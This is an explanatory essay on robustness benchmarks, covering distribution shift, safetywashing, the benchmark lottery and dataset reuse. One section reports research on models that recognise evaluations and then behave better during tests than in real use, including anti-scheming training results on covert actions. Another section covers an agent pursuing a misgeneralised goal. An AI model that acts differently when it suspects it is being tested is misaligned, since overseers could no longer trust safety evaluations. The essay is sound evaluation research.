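Another reader asked about the slope, or how much the safety score rises when capability does. A rank correlation ignores this, as three invented models show:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted test A | Shifted test B |
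|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Medium | 90% | 75% | 52% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 54% |

Both shifted tests have a 100% correlation with capability. Larger models may soon solve test A, but they would still be wrong nearly half the time on test B, so a safety researcher would have good reason to work on B. The team agreed that a benchmark with little variation between models is less open to safetywashing, because a real safety method could produce a noticeable gain, though they added that this isn't always true.

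A high correlation also doesn't mean that a property is unimportant. Ren and colleagues' argument is about where an extra researcher makes the most difference, and the post limits it to benchmarks that researchers try to push upward. It explicitly excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold. A clinic deciding whether to use an eye-screening program needs this kind of benchmark. If the program fails on dim photographs, the clinic's patients are at risk now, even if a model released in two years will do better.

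Timing matters for more powerful systems too. The LessWrong critic argued that what counts is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of capability. Suppose a model can run a power grid before it is robust to unusual weather. Although both abilities improve with scale, the grid could fail in unusual weather until the model becomes robust enough, and making models more capable faster wouldn't close the gap.

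The correlation also varies between applications. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anthony Corso and colleagues evaluated more than 500 models on three real-world datasets and found five measures of reliability to be largely independent, although some techniques improved all of them. In WILDS, accuracy on tumour images from familiar hospitals was a poor guide to accuracy on images from a new one. Someone who used the ImageNet-A figure to predict robustness in medicine could be badly wrong.

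Despite these objections, a developer who reports a higher ImageNet-A score for a larger model has shown little about safety beyond the model's gain in accuracy. Scores that adjust for a baseline help, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep using them. They note that early work on image corruptions proposed scores that controlled for capability, such as relative mCE, but later work moved towards scores that didn't. They would rather build the control into the benchmark than rely on researchers to apply it.

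### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The failures discussed so far make a model less accurate or less useful. An agent, which takes actions instead of naming objects, can fail in a more worrying way, by keeping all its skill after a shift and using it for something its developers didn't want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely, and rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

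Getting the coin and reaching the end fitted the training data equally well as goals, because the agent always achieved both at once. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because an agent that ignored the coin would then sometimes miss the reward.

The agent had learned a shortcut, much like a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. Unlike the classifier, which only gives a wrong label, an agent with the wrong goal carries out a whole sequence of effective actions toward that goal. Becoming better at the game could therefore make it better at reaching the wrong place.

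An accuracy-based benchmark can miss this in two ways. It may use the wrong shift. If testers changed the scenery and the obstacles but left the coin at the end, the agent would score well and look robust. Or it may use the right shift but record too little. Here are two invented agents after the coin has moved:

| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Loses its skill | 30% | 32% |
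| Keeps its skill, wrong goal | 30% | 95% |

A benchmark that counts coins gives the same 30% score to an agent that handles new levels badly and to one that handles them well but pursues the wrong goal, though the two need different remedies. Neither failure does any harm in a game. An agent with real powers could do more damage if it stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal, because it would be less likely to stop or get stuck before causing harm.

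In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues list this distinction among the verbal arguments for alignment research that they don't trust without measurements. They also observe that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks aren't capturing them. CoinRun shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in large language models, because researchers deliberately built the ambiguity into the training levels. To find out, testers would have to separate goals that usually coincide and record which one the model pursues.

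### When a model recognises the test

A test can differ from real use in ways that a model can detect, such as having a neat scenario, an obvious temptation or a fictional company. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, then moving from testing to use is a distribution shift, and the test score measures only the model's behaviour during testing.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models tested are now old, and the scores don't measure whether a model behaves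 differently when it suspects a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested it in 26 evaluations unlike its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, which would normally count as excellent robustness to shift. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The team found that making the model more aware of this reduced covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

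Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model behaved worse in some cases when researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that this makes safety testing before release harder.

A simple model shows how this can distort a score. Let q be the share of tests that a model recognises, t its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and u its rate otherwise. Testers then measure

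q × t + (1 − q) × u.

Suppose two models behave badly 0.5% of the time when they recognise a test (t) and 5% of the time otherwise (u). The first recognises 60% of the tests, so its measured rate of bad behaviour is 2.3%. The second is more capable and recognises 90%, so its measured rate is 0.95%, less than half as high. But if neither model mistakes real use for a test, both still behave badly 5% of the time in real use.

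If more capable models are better at recognising tests, a safety score can rise with capability while behaviour in use stays the same. Researchers using Ren and colleagues' method would then find a high correlation and might wrongly expect scale to solve the problem. Adding more shifted test sets wouldn't help if the model recognised all of them as tests. Testers would need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real work, or evidence from real use.

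## Whether more robustness benchmarks speed up progress

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues found that nothing they tested helped in every setting, so they wrote that researchers "may consider prioritizing the study of new robustness methods". They also encouraged researchers to evaluate future methods on several distribution shifts, including at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for ImageNet models.

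The advice is about priorities, which matter because a team that spends a year collecting photographs can't spend that year on a training method. It still leaves room for new benchmarks. The paper adds four datasets, and its introduction says that future research needs evaluation on more datasets.

### The argument for methods first

Hendrycks and colleagues go straight from "nothing helps everywhere" to "work on methods". To get from one to the other, the argument needs roughly these premises:

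1. Existing benchmarks already show that current methods fail under some shifts.
2. Those benchmarks are varied enough to identify a better method when somebody invents one.
3. An extra year of work on methods would improve robustness more than an extra year of work on benchmarks.

If all three hold, researchers should put methods first.

The first premise was well supported in 2020, and later tests such as WILDS added to the evidence. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), lists nine benchmarks of natural robustness and concludes that no single method protects against every kind of shift. The extra benchmarks mostly confirmed what Hendrycks and colleagues had already found. But the premise has to be checked again for each generation of models. ImageNet-C can no longer test whether a web-trained model fails on unfamiliar corruptions,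 so LAION-C uses different ones.

There is little direct evidence for or against the third premise, because nobody has compared how the same field would progress under different priorities. CLIP made the largest gains on several natural shifts because of its training data. Robustness benchmarks measured these gains, but it isn't clear that they caused them. Domain generalisation, on the other hand, had dozens of methods before DomainBed but no test that could show which of them worked.

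In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in information retrieval, the study of search engines. They cite earlier work that blamed a decade of stagnation on researchers not comparing new methods with the strongest existing ones.

The effect of an extra year also depends on how researchers already spend their time. Vanschoren reports in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, that only 4 of the 1,903 papers that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted in 2021 introduced datasets and another 10 introduced benchmarks, or 0.7% in total. NeurIPS then opened a separate track for such work, which accepted 174 of almost 500 submissions. Vanschoren wants the field to reward data work more. His figures show that many researchers were willing to do it once they could publish it, but not that the resulting datasets sped up progress.

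Taori and colleagues asked for both kinds of work because enlarging training sets was bringing diminishing returns. They later welcomed ImageNet-R as a response to their call for more tests.

### Six pairs of datasets

The second premise is the weakest, and Hendrycks and colleagues' own summary table shows why. Suppose a researcher can afford only two test sets and calls a method robust if it helps on both. The table covers four datasets, which make six pairs:

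| Pair of test sets | Methods that help on both |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images | All four |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | Larger models, augmentation |
| Real Blurry Images and ImageNet-R | Larger models, augmentation |
| DeepFashion Remixed and any of the others (three pairs) | None |

A researcher could therefore conclude that everything works, that half the methods work or that nothing does, without misreporting a single result.

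If a method helps on k of n datasets, it passes

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

of the pairs. Larger models and augmentation each help on three of the four datasets and pass three of the six pairs. Self-attention and pretraining each help on two and pass one pair.

Adding a fifth dataset changes the comparison. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues report that larger models, self-attention and pretraining help on ImageNet-A, while augmentation usually doesn't help much:

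| Method | Pairs passed, four datasets | Pairs passed, with ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 3 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Augmentation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Self-attention | 1 of 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Pretraining | 1 of 6 | 3 of 10 |

Without ImageNet-A, augmentation is level with larger models and well ahead of self-attention and pretraining. Adding ImageNet-A eliminates that lead, although the methods and trained networks are the same.

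This count is crude because it treats large and small gains alike, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the table "highly simplified". The results for DeepFashion Remixed also depend on their decision to count only gains that exceed the improvement under the original conditions. Still, a team that tested only on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the minimum they recommend, would conclude that augmentation works and would not learn that it fails on French shop fronts. The team could then spend years refining a method that doesn't help when the country changes.

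The count also shows which added benchmarks are useful. All four methods help on both ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images, so using the second benchmark adds no information about which methods pass. Adding either ImageNet-R or DeepFashion Remixed changes which methods pass.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues call it a "benchmark lottery" when a method looks superior for reasons other than being better, such as the choice of tasks. They demonstrated the effect by re-ranking methods on several well-known benchmarks using different subsets of the tasks.

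SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Ranking about 55 models on each set of four gave six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings across the 70 sets.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19 tasks, including ordinary photographs, medical images and simulated scenes. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on each task and compared each ranking with the overall one using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The average was about 0.60, which means that a typical task ordered about one in five pairs of models differently from the overall score. For some tasks the correlation was negative.

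Long Range Arena tests how well language-model designs handle long inputs. The design with the best overall score was good at most of the five tasks for which Dehghani and colleagues give rankings, but came first on none of them. They point out that averaging favours all-rounders, although a practitioner may need a model that excels at one task.

Part of this instability is harmless. Many of the SuperGLUE models are variants of the same design, with changes such as a different activation function, so their scores are probably close and a small change in the test can reorder them. First place also varies less than the order of the top three, with six different winners among the 55 models compared with 60 different top-three orders. The lottery is more harmful when the choice of tasks favours one kind of model. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to relate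 two or more texts. That favours transformers, which can compare the texts directly, and may have discouraged work on other designs.

#### Too many tests can be as bad as too few

More benchmarks would reduce the role of luck if every team used all of them. But if teams can choose which to use, adding benchmarks makes luck matter more, because each team can report the ones on which its method does best.

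Dehghani and colleagues found that research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, had no standard way to divide even its popular datasets into training and test data, and no standard score. In one example, the same methods ranked differently when researchers changed the score. In work on Atari video games, some papers used 49 games and others 57, and papers also differed on when a game counts as over. Dehghani and colleagues warn that this freedom to choose how to evaluate methods can slow a field down while creating an illusion of progress.

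Robustness research needs many tests, but researchers should have little freedom to choose among them, which suggests a fixed suite. *Shift happens*, a workshop at the 2022 ICML machine-learning conference, set out to build one for ImageNet models. The organisers planned to put every accepted dataset or new scoring method into one software package and report results as scorecards covering several properties. They also promised a citation file crediting everyone whose data a tester used, so that dataset makers would still be recognised when their work became part of a shared suite.

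The organisers complained that researchers still mostly evaluated vision models on ImageNet or on simulated or isolated shifts, as in ImageNet-C. By 2022, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and WILDS had all been available for at least a year, so part of the problem was that researchers used them too little.

### Few datasets get most of the use

Studies of machine learning as a whole suggest the same conclusion. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used a public catalogue that links papers to their datasets to study 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and 26,691 papers.

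For each task they measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets. Write xᵢ for the number of times papers used dataset i, n for the number of datasets and x̄ for the average use. The Gini coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄).

A task's Gini coefficient is 0 when all its datasets are used equally and 1 when a single dataset gets all the use. A task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, has a coefficient of 0.60. The median for the real tasks was also 0.60 by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The estimated change was smaller in language research, where the statistical model determined whether it was an increase or a decrease.

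These numbers probably understate the concentration, because Koch and colleagues left out datasets used only by their makers. They also found that researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks. In most tasks, though, the majority of papers used borrowed datasets, so researchers were ignoring many of the new ones their colleagues had made.

With familiar datasets, a well-funded institution can pay for the labels once, and everyone else can then compare methods cheaply on a single number without waiting for slower kinds of review. But the field risks learning to do well on a few datasets and mistaking this for general progress.

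Recent studies of narrower fields report similar habits. *LAND* (2026) covers neuromorphic research, which builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. The median paper in that field cites only one dataset, although the overall ratio of about 14 datasets cited for each new one looks like healthy reuse. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers on educational data and found 172 datasets, relatively few of which were heavily used. Two datasets that had won a prize in the field appeared in six papers each, while another prizewinner appeared in only one. Rewarding people for making datasets, as Vanschoren recommends, doesn't by itself ensure that others will use them.

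Vanschoren suggests that language-model benchmarks may be a recent exception to the trend towards fewer datasets, because models saturate them so quickly that researchers have to switch to new ones. If so, the difficulty of comparing results from year to year may now be a bigger problem for language-model research than everyone using the same test.

### When rankings survive a change of dataset

Vanschoren uses ImageNot, a dataset Salaudeen and Hardt introduced in 2024, to argue that some rankings deserve trust despite the lottery results. ImageNot has the same size and number of classes as ImageNet, but contains completely different pictures from the web, with noisier labels. Models were less accurate on ImageNot, but their ranking stayed the same. Vanschoren concludes that a benchmark with a stable ranking serves its purpose even if its labels are imperfect.

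This fits the results on ImageNetV2, where the order of the models also hardly changed. The ImageNot and ImageNetV2 results are compatible with the pair count because they mostly show whether a generally better image classifier stays better on other pictures, which it usually does. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared remedies whose benefits depend on what changes in the picture. Augmentation helps with altered textures but not with foreign buildings, so we have no reason to expect its rank to stay the same. A developer can put some trust in an ImageNet ranking when choosing a network, but needs tests with the relevant kind of shift when choosing a robustness method.

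Model rankings also become more stable as a benchmark adds tasks. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) tested 10 models on 22 tasks that involve classifying brain signals recorded by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. To simulate smaller benchmarks, it also ranked the models on random subsets of the tasks. Rankings based on five tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the tasks drawn. The correlation was 0.78 for the five tasks that an older benchmark in the field also includes.

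The larger suite was better at telling models apart. A typical subset of five tasks showed a statistically significant difference for only 2 of the 45 pairs of models, while the full set of 22 tasks showed one for 15 pairs. Two-thirds of the pairs still showed no significant difference, so a leaderboard that ranks the 10 models in order implies more certainty than the results support.

This is good evidence for adding tasks to a suite that everyone runs in full. It is weaker evidence for publishing another dataset on its own, because a dataset that only its makers use can't make anyone else's ranking more stable.

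### New tests from old data

Collecting and labelling data is expensive, as it was for GSM1k. It is cheaper to create a shift by dividing existing data so that the test set contains something scarce or missing in the training set.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this for self-driving cars. The models in question predict where vehicles and other road users will move next. The researchers took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a company that operates self-driving cars, and applied two functions:

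- c describes each scene, for example by counting the road users that don't affect the car.
- f uses that description to decide whether a scene goes into the training and validation data or the test.

Changing c produces a different shift, while the scenes still come from the same sensors in the same format. The researchers built three benchmarks this way. One tests on the 15% of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users. Those road users are deleted before testing, which shouldn't change the right answer. Another holds back for testing the 15% of scenes most relevant to safety, such as those where other vehicles cross the car's path. The third holds back road layouts unlike the rest, mainly long straight roads.

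When the scenes were split at random, the average error in the predicted final position was only 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. On the three shifted benchmarks, it was 21%, 11% and 13% higher. On the safety benchmark, the rate of predicted collisions also rose by about a quarter, which is more worrying than the modest rise in position error there.

#### Quality and stability

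Navarro and colleagues score each model in two ways. Both scores come from ratios of errors, so higher is better:

- quality = error of a simple baseline / error of the model
- stability = error of the model under a random split / error of the model under the shifted split.

The baseline sees only the car's own path, without a map or other traffic. For each error measure, the researchers take the square root of the ratio on the validation scenes times the ratio on the test scenes, then average over five measures. Averaging their results over the three shifted benchmarks gives:

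| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a Spearman correlation of −0.8. The baseline is the most stable model and also the worst, so a developer who picked the most stable model would get predictions that miss by several metres more. The accuracy gap has the same problem. Navarro and colleagues therefore report both scores.

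The stability score also depends on how difficult the test scenes are. The baseline scores above 1 only because of the road-layout benchmark, where its final position error was 7.7 metres on the test scenes, compared with 10.7 metres under the random split. Straight roads are easier to predict. Re-splitting keeps the sensors and format fixed, but not the difficulty. To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the scenes, the researchers could test the randomly trained models on the held-back scenes, leaving out any that those models had trained on. They also trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences between models, such as 0.97 and 0.99, may be due to chance.

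Low overlap between test sets doesn't guarantee new information either. The benchmarks for irrelevant road users and for safety share only 1% of their test scenes. They rank the five models differently on stability but identically on quality.

Re-splitting has two limits, whatever the choice of c. It can only produce shifts already in the data, so re-splitting photographs from North America could not have revealed the French shop-front problem. It also requires training a new model for each split. That is practical for a traffic model with a few million parameters, but not for CLIP or large language models, whose developers have already trained them on whatever data a tester would want to hold back.

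### Retiring old tests

Adding tests without removing any makes evaluation slower and fills papers with scores that no longer separate the models. Dehghani and colleagues describe a life cycle in which researchers adopt a benchmark, models improve rapidly on it, and it matures when the models reach human level or stop improving. Researchers may then compete for gains of a hundredth of a percentage point. Often somebody renews the benchmark with a harder or corrected version, and Dehghani and colleagues cite ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as renewals of ImageNet.

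Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found no standardised approach to deprecating datasets, which means withdrawing them or advising against their use. The best-known cases involve ethics. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew because it contained derogatory categories and offensive pictures. The Boston house prices dataset remains public so that researchers can check old results, but its maintainers discourage other uses.

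The Boston arrangement would suit ImageNet-C. Its makers could keep it public but mark it as unsuitable for comparing the strongest web-trained models, and reviewers could stop asking for it in papers on those models. Vanschoren reports that quite a few datasets from the NeurIPS track are instead no longer accessible because nobody planned for their upkeep.

Suites can also change their contents by rule. Vanschoren describes collections that keep adding datasets that meet fixed conditions, such as having between 500 and 100,000 examples. Other researchers have tried to make suites smaller. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024) measures how similar a benchmark's tasks are, so that testers can evaluate models on fewer of them. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for a small set of datasets that ranks models in the same order as the full pool.

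It is sensible to preserve the ranking of methods when cutting tests from a robustness suite to save computing time, but an unchanged ranking isn't enough reason to drop a test. A team that dropped Real Blurry Images and kept only ImageNet-C's simulated blur would pick the right method but overestimate how well it works.

### When a new benchmark earns its cost

A benchmark is worth making if its results would change what somebody does, such as which model a hospital buys or which problem a research group works on. Given this, the cases above suggest five conditions.

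**A new benchmark helps when it tests something that existing benchmarks miss.** Its makers can check this on a small sample before collecting the full dataset. They run a varied set of existing models and remedies on the sample and compare the results with those on older benchmarks. If the gains are similar in order and size, the new benchmark adds little. The models need to be varied because near-identical networks tend to perform similarly on any benchmark.

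**A good model should be able to do well on the benchmark.** Low scores may only mean that the pictures are illegible or the labels are wrong. Benchmark makers can rule this out by testing people on the same pictures, or by training a model on similar shifted data to see how much its score rises.

A useful benchmark is large enough to distinguish the models being compared. If two models are each right about half the time and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies on n pictures is √(0.5/n). That is 2.2 percentage points for 1,000 pictures and 0.7 for 10,000, so a set of 1,000 can't reliably detect a gain of two points. If the models tend to fail on the same pictures, comparing them picture by picture is more precise.

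**The shift is new to the models being tested.** If the benchmark's makers can't establish this, as is often the case for web-trained models, the test may still predict performance on similar data, but they shouldn't present it as a measure of how a model handles unfamiliar data.

Dehghani and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define the problem, the data and the score, and to publish rules for use as well as code, so that other people run the benchmark in the same way. They suggest limiting how much a team may tune its model, because a larger tuning budget can make a method look better than it is. They also want reviewers to treat benchmark scores as a sanity check on new ideas, without requiring a record score. Somebody has to keep the data online, and people are more likely to look at the results if the benchmark joins an existing suite.

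A test that meets these conditions may still not be worth collecting if a re-split of existing data would answer the same question.

ImageNet-R met the first condition in 2020 because it showed a benefit from augmentation that ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet had not. Another collection of paintings and cartoons would now add little for web-trained models, because their scores would be as hard to interpret as CLIP's. Images of shop fronts from several more countries would be more useful, because they could show whether the French result was specific to France and whether pretraining or larger models help where augmentation didn't.

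The same conditions help to decide when methods should come first. WILDS already documents large drops in performance at new hospitals and new wildlife cameras, and the methods tried on the camera data barely helped. Another camera dataset would mostly show the same drops, so researchers who care about that problem should work on methods. If a language model may have trained on the test questions, or detects when it is being tested, nobody can be sure how large the failure is. A new method would be premature there, because there would be no reliable way to find out whether it worked.
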